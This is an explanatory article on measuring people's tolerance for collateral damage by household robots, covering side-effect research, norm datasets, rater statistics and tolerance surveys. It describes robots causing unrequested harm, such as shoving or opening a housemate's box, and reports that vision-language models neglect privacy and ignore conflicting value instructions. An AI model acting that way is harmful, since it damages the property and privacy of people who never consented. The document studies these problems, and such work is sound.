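# Eliciting Everyday Norms About Acceptable Collateral Damage in Household Robot Tasks

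## What does a request to a household robot leave unsaid?

A household robot does chores in a home, such as vacuuming, folding laundry, and fetching things. Its owner tells it what to do in ordinary language, naming a result but leaving out almost everything they would mind the robot doing along the way. Suppose the owner says, "Bring me my glasses from the study." The study door is closed, the glasses are on a shelf right beside a vase, and a cardboard box that belongs to the owner's housemate stands in front of the shelf. The owner mentioned none of this, and may not know that the box is there.

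The robot's arm might catch the vase and break it. Most people would think of this mishap first, and it is probably the easiest to talk about, because a vase has a price. But the robot can also bring the glasses back without breaking anything and still have done something people object to. It might open the closed door without knocking while somebody inside is on a call, or climb on the desk chair to reach the shelf. People would then be objecting to the means, which is the way a robot carries out a request, including the objects it uses and the rooms it passes through. The robot might also push the housemate's box aside, or look inside it for the glasses. This is property intrusion, which is touching, moving, using or entering what belongs to someone who has not agreed to it.

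People can accept one kind of collateral damage and refuse another. Someone who does not mind a broken flea-market vase may be furious that the robot opened a box, even if nothing is missing from it. The person making the request can forgive damage to their own vase, or say in advance that it does not matter. But if the box belongs to a housemate who has not agreed to its being opened, the person making the request cannot agree on the housemate's behalf.

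All of this is called collateral damage, meaning unrequested harm that a robot causes to things or to people's interests while doing a task. Interrupting a phone call counts because it harms a person's interests, even though it damages no object.

### Norms, preferences and the rules of one house

Whether the robot may move the box depends on people's norms and preferences about moving boxes. A norm is a group's shared expectation about what one may, must or must not do. Knocking on a closed door is a norm in many places. A preference is what one person wants, whether or not others share it, such as having their glasses carried by the frame. A household rule is a norm that holds in one home but may not hold in another. For example, a closed study door in one flat may mean that someone is working and nobody should come in, while the neighbours close theirs to keep the cat out and let anyone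 walk through.

What people usually do can also differ from what they think one ought to do, a distinction social psychologists draw between descriptive and injunctive norms. Plenty of people have nudged a housemate's box along the floor with one foot, but some of them would sincerely say no if a researcher asked whether it is all right to move other people's belongings without permission. So a designer who wants to know where the limits lie may get a stricter limit by asking "what is acceptable?" than by asking "what would you do?". Norms in the sense of what one may, must or must not do concern what is acceptable.

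Elicitation means getting people to reveal their norms or preferences, by survey, rating task, interview or correction. One common tool is the vignette, a short description of a situation that survey participants judge. An acceptability rating is a participant's judgment of how acceptable the action is, given as yes or no or on a numbered scale. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected vignettes about breaking familiar rules, including the rule against jumping a queue. Four of 86 people said that someone whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front, while 76 of 86 said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order without waiting. The rule was the same in both cases, but the circumstances changed most people's answer.

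Vignettes are appealing for robot research because a researcher can swap a flea-market vase for an heirloom, hold everything else fixed, and see whether people change their minds. The same collection includes vignettes about altering a neighbour's property. The obvious weakness of the method is that the damage is hypothetical.

### Why a correct objective can still do harm

An AI system that plans its own actions compares possible plans using an objective, a formula that scores how well each plan turns out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's objective is to deliver the glasses in as few seconds as possible. The delivery takes 40 seconds if the robot shoves the box aside, 70 if it lifts the box out of the way and puts it back afterwards, and 180 if it finds the housemate and asks. The robot therefore shoves the box. It would do the same if the box were full of crystal, because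 nothing in the formula refers to the box, and anything the formula leaves out has no effect on a plan's score.

AI researchers call the resulting harm a negative side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines these as "undesired effects of an agent's actions" that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. An agent is any system that acts on its own. The paper does not cover system failures or deliberate attacks, so it excludes a vase that falls because a motor seized, although that is also collateral damage.

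A robot sometimes causes side effects because its builders gave it the wrong goal. But Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the system knows too little or because it works in a different environment from the one where it was tested. Their example is a set of self-driving cars in Boston that were instructed not to run into obstacles, as any passenger would want. The cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and did not move, because they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. Their developers later added that knowledge and did not need to change the goal.

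A robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal mess and kept cleaning, spreading it around the house. Another, in South Korea, sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. That hazard came to light only after the vacuums reached Asia, presumably because the developers had assumed people sleep in beds.

The glasses fit this pattern. The speaker does want them soon, so the objective is right but incomplete. The robot doesn't know that the box is the housemate's or that housemates mind what happens to their things, and it would not learn this from better cameras. The same paper notes that a robot may see the scratch it has just made on a wall and still be unable to tell that the scratch is unwelcome.

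One repair is to subtract points for harm, but it is unclear how many, because seconds and a housemate's irritation come in different units. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have worked on a scheme that ranks the two aims instead of adding them up. The task comes first, avoiding side effects comes second, and a quantity called slack sets how much task performance the robot may give up to avoid side effects. If T is the shortest possible delivery time and *s* is the slack, both in seconds, the robot considers only plans that take at most T + *s* and picks the least harmful. Here T is 40. With a slack of 20, the robot can only shove the box. With 30, it can lift the box and put it back. It needs a slack of 140 to go and ask.

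One number therefore determines how the robot treats the housemate. The mathematics does not supply that number, because it depends on how much harm users will tolerate. Someone has to learn this from users, as one survey of 183 people tried to do. The scheme's inventors acknowledge that it does not suit harms that threaten anyone's safety, because the task always comes first. Some side effects are also unavoidable. If the box blocks the only way to the shelf, the robot must either do something to the box or leave the glasses where they are. A user who understands this may knowingly accept the harm, and in that case the authors see no conflict between the system and the user's values.

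Nobody who asks for coffee wants it "no matter what it takes", so a speaker could try to state the conditions. Jin and colleagues try this, and suggest that the speaker means something closer to a request to fetch coffee if it or a reasonable substitute is available at a reasonable price and within a reasonable time, provided that the errand is unlikely to endanger others or get in the way of more important goals. The speaker also wants their own goals treated as somewhat more important than other people's, on this reading.

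The sentence is now five times as long and still unfinished. It uses "reasonable" three times, each time in place of a judgment that the speaker has not spelled out. "Somewhat" is even vaguer, because it leaves open how far one person's wish for glasses outweighs another person's wish to have a box left alone. Most people could decide that for a particular box on a particular afternoon, but hardly anyone could write down the rule they were using.

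This is the reason to ask people about particular situations and look for a pattern in their answers. Jin and colleagues grant that values vary between cultures and individuals, and that one person can give contradictory judgments, but they think a given population's answers to a given kind of case follow systematic trends. Their participants all lived in the United States, so their data cannot show whether the same trends hold in other countries.

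### From the planner to the living room

This now matters in practice because vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text, serve as high-level planners for robots. The VLM receives the request and a picture from the robot's camera, then produces the next step, such as "move the box to the left", which other software turns into movement. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use VLMs this way in household robots and evaluate them mainly on whether they finish the task and how efficiently. If nobody writes a rule about housemates' boxes, the robot still runs, and what the model learned about boxes and doors in training determines what the robot touches.

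There is some reason to worry that models give privacy too little weight when choosing a household robot's actions. Han and colleagues showed ten vision-language models thousands of household scenes and had each model choose the robot's next action from a list. In one scene, the robot is sorting items in a storage area for donation or disposal, and it brings in an empty bin while the owner is absorbed in a box of keepsakes. Across the scenes, the models tended to choose actions that served safety or fitted people's routines, and less often chose ones that protected privacy. The scenes were synthetic, and the test concerned competing values in general and did not measure how much damage is acceptable. Still, a closed door and somebody else's box are partly matters of privacy, so the worry extends to how a robot would treat them.

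Few homes had such a robot in late 2026, robot vacuums aside. The clearest case is Memo, made by the American startup Sunday, which went into 20 homes that autumn. According to company figures reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo did 121 laundry-folding jobs involving 1,860 garments, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. Family members could set in an app how they wanted their clothes sorted and stacked, and the robot's model took those settings as input without further training. These are narrow preferences, such as which pile the socks go on. The published figures also cover hardware faults (there were none) but don't include a count of household things the robot damaged or disturbed.

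Other machines were further from working alone in a home, or had not arrived:

- Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of the trials, as Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports.
- Tau Robotics offered a humanoid cleaner in San Francisco at $30 an hour. A person was steering it remotely, according to De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, so a human being was still deciding what to do about the vase.
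- The company 1X had promised to put its humanoid NEO into homes before the end of the year, and Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, was still calling it "upcoming" in early November. Operators will steer NEO at first too, as Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes.
- Tesla was aiming for late 2027 for the first customer deliveries of its Optimus robot, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

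Sunday and Figure train their models on data recorded from people. That presumably teaches a robot what people usually do when a box is in their way, which may be to shove it.

Laundry lets a company largely put off the question of collateral damage, which helps explain why so many of these companies began with it. A dropped shirt is rarely damaged, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard observes in 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), and a folding robot can stay in one spot while people bring the clothes to it. Fetching makes the question much harder to avoid, since the robot has to pass through doors and reach around other people's things. Yet the industry expects fetching to be among the first tasks robots take on in ordinary homes, within three to five years, according to 龚 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*.

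## How is a dataset of household norms built?

A dataset of household norms collects people's answers to questions such as whether a robot may push a housemate's box aside. One person's answer is weak evidence of a norm, so researchers put many such questions to many people. They have to choose the situations, present them in words or pictures, choose an answer format, recruit participants, and reduce the answers to one label per item. Each of these choices can change the result.

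Researchers have built datasets of household norms in very different ways. A US survey paired everyday behaviours with everyday places. Researchers in Cambridge and Ankara had people rate a robot in simulated living rooms. For RobotValues, the set of household scenes in which models tended to neglect privacy, language models wrote the scenes, the robot's options and the reactions of the people affected. None of these teams set out to measure collateral damage, but anyone who did would face the same design choices.

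### Choosing the situations

The most orderly method is to list behaviours and places, then pair each behaviour with each place. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey that paired 37 behaviours with 15 places, giving 555 scenarios. The behaviours include eating, shouting and bringing a dog, and the places include a church, a job interview, a family dinner and one's own room. Because every behaviour is paired with every place, an analyst can tell whether people object to shouting in general or only in certain places, such as a church. The pairing also produces questions that researchers might not think to ask, such as whether it is acceptable to do a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview.

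The bias comes from the lists. None of the 37 behaviours involves breaking, moving or borrowing anything, and a human always performs them. The survey therefore can't measure what people think of a robot that scratches a table, however many people take part.

The number of ratings needed grows quickly as the lists get longer. A set about the housemate's box might combine six objects with four sizes of damage and five possible owners, which gives 120 vignettes. At 40 ratings each, that takes 4,800 ratings, or 96 people who rate 50 vignettes apiece. Adding ten different rooms raises this to 960 people.

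Drawing combinations at random takes less work. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) did this in *Mind Your Manners!* to build MANNERS-DB, a set of 1,000 scenes in a simulated living room. Their program placed up to nine people in the room, sometimes with children, an animal or music, and varied how far everyone stood from the robot and who faced whom. It drew the values evenly across their ranges, so unusual arrangements appear about as often as ordinary ones. This makes the dataset good for learning how distance matters, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robot would offend people in a real home.

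Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the task in *NormBank*. They gave people a behaviour and a setting, and asked under what circumstances the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is still checking in. This method brings out exceptions that a researcher working alone would miss. It produced 155,000 norms, but most of the behaviours came from a language model, GPT-3, rather than from the participants.

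A dataset can also be built from real footage. For *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) took clips from a large collection of first-person video and asked what the camera wearer should do next, which produced 1,853 questions from 1,077 videos. Using real footage keeps researchers from inventing implausible scenes, but it limits the dataset to events that someone filmed, and people presumably seldom film themselves damaging someone else's belongings.

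### Putting a situation into words or pictures

A written vignette can state that the box belongs to a housemate, but readers fill in the unstated details differently. When Strimling and colleagues gave the survey task to language models, they explained in the instructions that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. "The robot moves the box" is at least as vague, since it could mean nudging the box or carrying it to the cellar.

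Raters for MANNERS-DB saw pictures of a robot in a living room. A circle around the robot or an arrow in front of it showed where it would act, and the raters scored actions such as vacuuming, mopping, and carrying drinks or furniture. Pictures convey distance and crowding far better than sentences do, but they don't show who owns a box, and they may not show whether a vase is an heirloom or came from a flea market. The actions also always went to plan, so the raters didn't judge accidents such as the robot knocking something over while vacuuming.

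People may also judge a robot's actions differently from a picture than they would in the same room. Raters found most actions more appropriate the further the robot was from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. The exception was starting a conversation, which they rated most appropriate when the robot was closest, within the distance that people usually reserve for family and lovers. This surprised Tjomsland and colleagues, because earlier research had found that people want a new robot to keep further away. One possible explanation is that the raters were looking at pictures, not standing half a metre from a robot.

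Real pictures of suitable scenes are hard to find. For *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for photographs that looked like a robot's view and raised a question of manners, and kept 223. They generated the other 1,812 scenes with image models. Their paper opens with an example of property intrusion, in which a robot fetches water in someone else's glass. A picture of this scene has to include a clue that the glass is someone else's, such as a half-eaten meal beside it.

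### Choosing the form of the answer

Participants in the 555-scenario survey answered on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the MANNERS-DB raters used a scale from 1 to 5. These scales capture degrees of approval, but the robot has to either push the box or leave it alone, so somebody must decide which score counts as permission. If pushing the box averages 3.4 out of 5, one developer may take that as a yes and another as a no. A yes-or-no question leaves this decision to the participants, but it records "I suppose so" and "of course" as the same answer.

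Some answer formats measure something other than acceptability. In NormBank, the label "unexpected" covers both behaviour that is forbidden or taboo and behaviour that people merely think very unlikely. This mixes injunctive norms with descriptive ones, so it is unclear which label common but slightly rude behaviour should get.

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked people to pick the actions they would prefer from five options, after removing any that were not socially reasonable. The answers show which actions people prefer, but not which they would forbid. Someone who would rather have the robot lift a box than ask about it has not said that asking would be wrong, and the options that most people would forbid had already been removed.

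### Finding people to answer

The survey of 555 scenarios also had 555 participants, all in the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced the sample by gender, age, political views and education. Each participant rated only 50 scenarios, since people would be unlikely to rate all 555 carefully.

Tjomsland and colleagues used a crowdsourcing site and collected about 15 answers per scene from English speakers. A trap question asked whether the picture contained a child or an animal, which catches people who click through without looking. MannersDB+, a later extension, covers three different robots with 1,000 scenes each and nine actions, as Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), in *GRACE*, describe. It has far fewer answers per scene. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, count 9,238 annotations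 from 444 people, which comes to about three per scene. (The GRACE paper gives 9,238 as the number of people, apparently by mistake.)

The way researchers select raters can also create agreement or disagreement. Fang and colleagues gave candidate raters 20 trial questions, had an expert correct the majority answer to each, and hired the candidates whose answers best matched the corrected ones. They present the high agreement among their raters as a sign of reliable labels. Some of that agreement must come from the hiring, because a careful person with unusual views would have failed the trial.

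For RobotEQ 3.0, the same laboratory instead gave twenty people a 78-item questionnaire on things like personality and trust in robots, and kept the ten whose answers differed most. Those ten then disagreed a good deal about what the robot should do. Neither study can show how much ordinary people disagree.

Reader polls collect answers without recruiting participants. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, polled people about two fictional patients, and Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, tells her care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else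 owned it.

These percentages describe only the people who chose to answer, who were probably more interested in robots than most people. It is not known how many others saw the poll and didn't respond. More responses would not have fixed this, since they would have come from the same sort of reader.

The shift between the two versions is more informative, because the same people answered both. Almost half of those who said that a patient's own robot should always obey said that somebody else's robot never should. So ownership can change people's judgments, though the poll doesn't measure how common this is in the general public. The poll varied who owned the robot, not who owned the things it might damage. When asked directly whether the owner should matter, respondents split evenly. Asking only the direct question would have missed most of the effect, which is a good reason to vary the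 owner within the vignettes.

### How many answers are enough?

If a researcher repeated a survey with new people from the same population, the averages would be slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For an average rating, it is *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of ratings and *s* is their standard deviation, roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average.

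Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario and a median standard error of 0.32. Multiplying that error by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of about 2 points on the ten-point scale for a typical scenario. (If 555 people each rated 50 scenarios and the ratings were spread evenly, each scenario would have about 50 ratings, and the standard deviation would be about 2.3.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.63 points here. If a scenario averaged 6.0, the population's average would plausibly lie between 5.4 and 6.6, which is precise enough for most purposes.

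The largest standard error in the survey was 0.53, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4. The standard deviation would have been 4.5 if half the participants had answered 0 and the other half 9. So participants disagreed widely on at least one scenario, and few of them gave an answer close to the average.

For a yes-or-no question, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who say yes and *n* is the number of respondents. With 60 respondents evenly divided, this is √(0.25/60), or 0.065, and the 95% margin of error is 12.7 percentage points. The true share could be from 37% to 63%, so the researcher can't tell which answer most people would give. It takes about 385 respondents to reduce the margin to 5 points.

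Comparing two vignettes is even harder. If 60 people judge a robot that pushes a box of old magazines, another 60 judge one that pushes a box of letters, and opinion is again close to evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference is 18 points. Chance alone could then explain a gap between 55% accepting the first and 40% accepting the second. Asking the same people both questions usually helps, because each person's general strictness then affects both answers.

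MannersDB+ has three ratings per scene, which is too few to estimate precisely how people would rate any single scene. If a scene's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, their average has a standard error of 0.58, and the 95% confidence interval extends more than a point either way. A model trained on thousands of such scenes can still learn the general trends because the errors partly cancel out.

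Sample size also depends on whether *n* counts people or answers. Ten people made all 18,000 annotations in RobotEQ 3.0, so a claim about what people in general would prefer rests on a sample of ten. Even if the researchers had drawn those ten at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be 31 percentage points.

### Turning many answers into one

Most builders want a single label per item so that they can train or test a model on it. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) averages the roughly three ratings of each MannersDB+ scene and treats the result as the "ground truth". But if two people rate an action 1 and two rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had rated it 3. A robot should probably treat these cases very differently, because in the first case the action would upset half the household. Ozbey and colleagues object to averaging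 for this reason, and their StARS system predicts each person's rating instead.

RobotEQ uses a majority vote among at least three raters. With so few, the label can easily be wrong. If 60% of people think the robot may move the box, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters agree with them is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the dataset would record moving the box as improper, and someone who later saw only the label could not tell whether the raters were unanimous.

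Some builders remove disputed items. Fang and colleagues send actions with low agreement to experts, who decide whether to discard them. For EgoNormia, two people checked each question, and the authors settled any disagreement. Human test-takers then chose both the official action and the official reason 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model in the study. The human score is less impressive because the builders wanted questions on which people agree. Removing disputed items produces a clean test, but it tends to exclude the cases where rules differ between households.

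### What agreement between raters means

Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each judge 100 things a robot might do, and they agree on 85. If each of them said yes to 90 of the 100, then two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 82 anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

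Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two raters' kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each had said yes to half the items, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 85 matches would have given a kappa of 0.70. A dataset full of acts that nearly everyone forbids can therefore have a low kappa even though the raters rarely disagree.

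For numbered scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the scenes. It is 1 if everybody gives a scene the same score and scenes differ, and 0 if the scene makes no difference to the ratings. In MANNERS-DB, the figure for a single rater ranges from 0.04 for carrying drinks to 0.34 for mopping. Averaging over all of a scene's raters raises these to 0.35 and 0.86. (The published averages fit about twelve raters per scene, and not the fifteen that the paper mentions.)

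Averaging more raters makes the labels more reliable. If a single rater's reliability is ρ, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). Assuming that people agreed about as well in MannersDB+, averaging three raters would give a reliability of 0.61 for mopping and 0.12 for carrying drinks. A model's failure to predict the drinks labels might therefore be due to noise in the labels rather than a flaw in the model.

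Tjomsland and colleagues also report Cronbach's alpha values of 0.885 and 0.851 for the two groups of actions, which they interpret as good agreement. But alpha measures whether several answers rise and fall together. If they computed it across the eight actions in each group, a high value would mean that people who mind the mopping also tend to mind the vacuuming, but two raters could still disagree about both actions.

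Carelessness surely explains some low agreement, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the low agreement about carrying drinks. People may really differ about whether a robot should carry drinks through a crowded room. Or they may think it is fine nearly everywhere, in which case ratings would hardly differ between scenes, and that alone would make the intraclass correlation low. Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that carrying drinks is less intrusive than mopping and more ambiguous to judge, which fits either explanation.

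Asking the same person twice is the best way to tell real disagreement from inconsistent answers. Zhang and colleagues repeated 20 scenes without telling participants and gave more weight to people whose answers stayed the same. If one person allows the robot to move a box both times and another forbids it both times, they really disagree, and adding raters will not resolve the disagreement.

When outside evaluators checked NormBank's annotations, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace the disagreements to differences in people's age, profession and outlook. One participant, who apparently knew a Cambodian New Year tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. The second participant had not been careless, and a majority might well have agreed with them.

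A robot can also use disagreement among raters. Doğan and colleagues sort scenes into two groups by how much the raters' scores vary. Their system relies on a language model's guess about what is appropriate when people tend to agree, and brings in human explanations when they don't.

### When language models write everything

Han and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having no participants. They argue that collecting data in real homes is slow and invades people's privacy, so they generated their dataset, RobotValues. Each scene starts from the profile of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. One profile describes a 53-year-old married woman who lives in a Libyan city with a parent-in-law and works part-time. A language model then generates a household scene around the person in which a robot has to make a decision.

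Next, a model proposes 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value. The values come from two earlier lists, one of which is Li and colleagues' ten norms for household robots. A model then writes, in the first person, how each person in the scene would react to each action, and infers from these reactions which value the action prioritizes. Finally, an image generator draws the scene as the robot would see it.

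Another language model checked the results at each stage. In a trial run it had rated items from 1 to 5 and given a 4 or more in over 85% of cases, so Han and colleagues made it answer yes or no. Of 16,000 planned scenarios, 12,880 passed the check for realism and coherence, and 10,073 were left after checks on the actions, values and images. One author then spent about 30 hours looking through all of these and removed another 1,366 for problems such as malformed bodies and impossible objects. This left 8,707 scenes with 59,612 actions.

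To test the automatic checks, two of the authors judged about 100 items from each and compared their judgments with the model's. They measured agreement with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the model passes bad items or rejects good ones. Averaged over the separate criteria, F1 was between 0.88 and 0.98. It was only 0.68 for the overall decision to accept or reject a scenario, so the model and the authors often disagreed about which scenarios were good enough.

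Han and colleagues then ranked the values behind the ten vision-language models' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which was designed for paired comparisons. Each value *i* has a strength *w*ᵢ and is chosen over value *j* with probability *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ). If a vision-language model has the robot mop up a spill when it could have left two people to talk in private, safety has been chosen over privacy. The scores reflect the models' neglect of privacy, and the protection of sensitive information also scored low in several models.

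The models were also poor at following instructions about values. They chose a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when Han and colleagues told them to prioritise a value they already favoured, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the instruction conflicted with their usual choice. Picking at random would have scored about 20%. Part of the problem was that the models did not always recognise which value an action served, but even when they did, they got no more than 29% of the conflicting cases right.

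Training on other RobotValues scenes raised one small model's score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models were also small, with two to eight billion parameters, and Han and colleagues left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The results may not hold for the much larger models available in late 2026.

RobotValues is a reasonable way to find out which values models favor. If the actions are labeled correctly, counting choices shows that a model picks privacy less often than safety, without human raters. To judge whether it picks privacy too rarely, one would have to know how often people would want privacy to come first in the same scenes, and nobody asked them. The Libyan woman's reaction is a language model's idea of what someone like her might say. The profiles cover 64 countries, but the dataset contains no answers about robots from people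 in any of them.

Two design rules also exclude much of what matters for collateral damage. The checker rejects reckless actions, so it would probably reject a plan that smashes the vase. The conflict in each scene must also be visible in a single picture and can't depend only on things like private memories or earlier agreements, so a scene couldn't depend only on whether the housemate has agreed to let the robot move the box.

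### Does any of them vary the damage or the owner?

| Dataset | Who gives the answers | Form of answer | Closest it comes to damage or ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555-scenario survey, used by Strimling and colleagues | 555 people in the US | 0 to 9 | "In one's own room" is one of the places |
| MANNERS-DB, by Tjomsland and colleagues | About 15 online raters per scene | 1 to 5 | Carrying big objects near people |
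| NormBank, by Ziems and colleagues | US crowd workers | Expected, okay or unexpected | Workers could add conditions of their own |
| EgoNormia, by Rezaei and colleagues | Two checkers per question, then the authors | Best of five actions, and all sensible ones | Its privacy category includes respect for possessions |
| RobotEQ, by Fang and colleagues | At least three selected raters per action | Proper, improper or invalid | Someone else's glass, as an example |
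| RobotValues, by Han and colleagues | Language models | One value per action | 8% of the actions put privacy first |

None of these designs varies the size of the damage or who owns the damaged thing. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses ASIMOV, another large generated dataset for robots, to test whether models recognise actions that are unsafe because of the kinds of things involved. A robot could do well on such a test and still do things that people in a shared flat object to, such as looking through a housemate's box, which is usually safe.

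EgoNormia and RobotEQ probably contain some questions about other people's belongings. But to learn how much it matters who owns an object, a researcher needs pairs of questions that keep the act and the object the same and change only the owner, such as the speaker's own box and the housemate's. The NormBank workers chose the conditions themselves, so they could have written such pairs, but they weren't instructed to.

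## How much breakage and mess will people tolerate from a robot?

A handful of studies have looked at how people respond when robots spill, spoil or break things. In one survey, people said whether they would put up with a side effect. In a questionnaire, they judged how big a mistake was. In an experiment, researchers counted how many people still helped a robot after it had damaged groceries in front of them. These studies all help show how much damage people will tolerate, but in none of them did researchers directly ask whether the robot may do something that causes it.

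Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed 183 people in 2021 about a robot vacuum and a self-driving vehicle. Respondents would tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety, but they wanted them reduced. Two of the three researchers also ran a similar survey about a household robot, in which respondents disagreed more than a summary like this would suggest.

### Water on the wall

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) recruited 500 people for the household survey in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. They invited 300 of these people to the main survey, choosing only people over the age of 30 because older workers are less likely to click through without reading. After discarding responses that were incomplete or took less than a minute, they had 180 about a household robot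 and 180 about a self-driving car.

About 77% of respondents said they would tolerate a household robot spraying water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride from a car driving fast over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate it braking hard at stop signs. Neither car behavior hurts anyone, so people evidently distinguish even between side effects that are far from dangerous.

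Respondents also gave a tolerance score from 1 to 5, and the household robot averaged 3.06. Few respondents may have felt the mild acceptance this average suggests, because the scores varied widely. The published margin of error (±0.197) implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, close to the 1.41 that would result if equal numbers of people had picked each score. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one household would accept.

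The yes-or-no answers and the scores aren't entirely consistent either. About 138 people said they would tolerate the water, but 61 gave a score of 1 or 2, so at least 19 people must have done both. Perhaps they meant that they would keep the robot but resent it.

The survey's most useful question was whether respondents would put a protective sheet over the surface. Some 74% were willing to, and 64% of those (about 48% of all respondents) would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer didn't supply it. At least half the respondents must have said both that they would tolerate the water and that they would cover the wall against it, so saying they would tolerate it can't have meant that they didn't mind it.

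People may also become less tolerant if a mishap keeps happening. While 52% said the water did not affect their trust in the robot's abilities, another 34% said it might if nobody reduced the problem over time. The survey described a single mishap, but a robot that cleans the floor every day could spray the same wall each time.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein wanted these answers because their method gives the user a job. The robot shows the user how it intends to do the task, and the user estimates the penalty for its side effects. If the penalty exceeds the user's tolerance threshold, the user looks for a change to the room that would help, such as moving a vase. The value of a change is

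U = (*N*₁ − *N*₂) − *C*

where *N*₁ is the penalty before the change, *N*₂ is the penalty after it, and *C* is what the change costs the user, all in the same units. In their simulation, knocking over a vase costs 5 points and moving it out of the way costs 1. If the robot would otherwise certainly hit the vase, moving it is worth 5 − 0 − 1 = 4 points. A user whose threshold is 5 or higher would leave the vase where it is and let the robot break it.

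The simulation also gives a 5-point penalty for dirtying a rug. The researchers chose these penalties themselves. They could not have taken them from the survey, because a score of 3 out of 5 for a wet wall does not convert into points for a vase. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) treat tolerance as a separate setting for each user. They suggest that an owner might prefer some dirt if the robot needed ten times as long to keep a box off the rug. That is plausible, but respondents to the household survey did not have to choose between dirt and delay.

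### Twenty mistakes in order of size

A ranking of mishaps would at least show whether people consider damage to a vase and damage to a rug similarly serious. In *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) asked 50 people aged 19 to 63 to imagine living with a companion robot that sometimes gets things wrong, and to rate 20 mistakes from 1 (small error) to 7 (big error). The researchers deliberately did not describe the robot because they wanted people to react to the mistakes rather than to a particular machine.

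| What the robot does | Average rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Puts your phone in the toaster when asked to charge it | 6.18 | 5.85–6.51 |
| Tells a visitor something private about you | 6.12 | 5.71–6.53 |
| Leaves the cooker on after making dinner | 5.62 | 5.14–6.10 |
| Leaves your hamster outside in the cold | 5.62 | 5.15–6.09 |
| Forgets to remind you of a job interview | 5.60 | 5.18–6.02 |
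| Puts leftover food in the washing machine | 5.58 | 5.16–6.00 |
| Brings a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.28 | 4.74–5.82 |
| Plays loud music when you have just fallen asleep | 4.70 | 4.23–5.17 |
| Brings vinegar instead of water | 4.54 | 4.00–5.08 |
| Burns your T-shirt while ironing | 4.44 | 3.95–4.93 |
| Heats up the juice you wanted cold | 4.40 | 3.85–4.95 |
| Brings salt instead of sugar | 4.14 | 3.59–4.69 |
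| Spills coffee on your carpet | 4.08 | 3.55–4.61 |
| Brings an orange instead of coffee | 4.04 | 3.43–4.65 |
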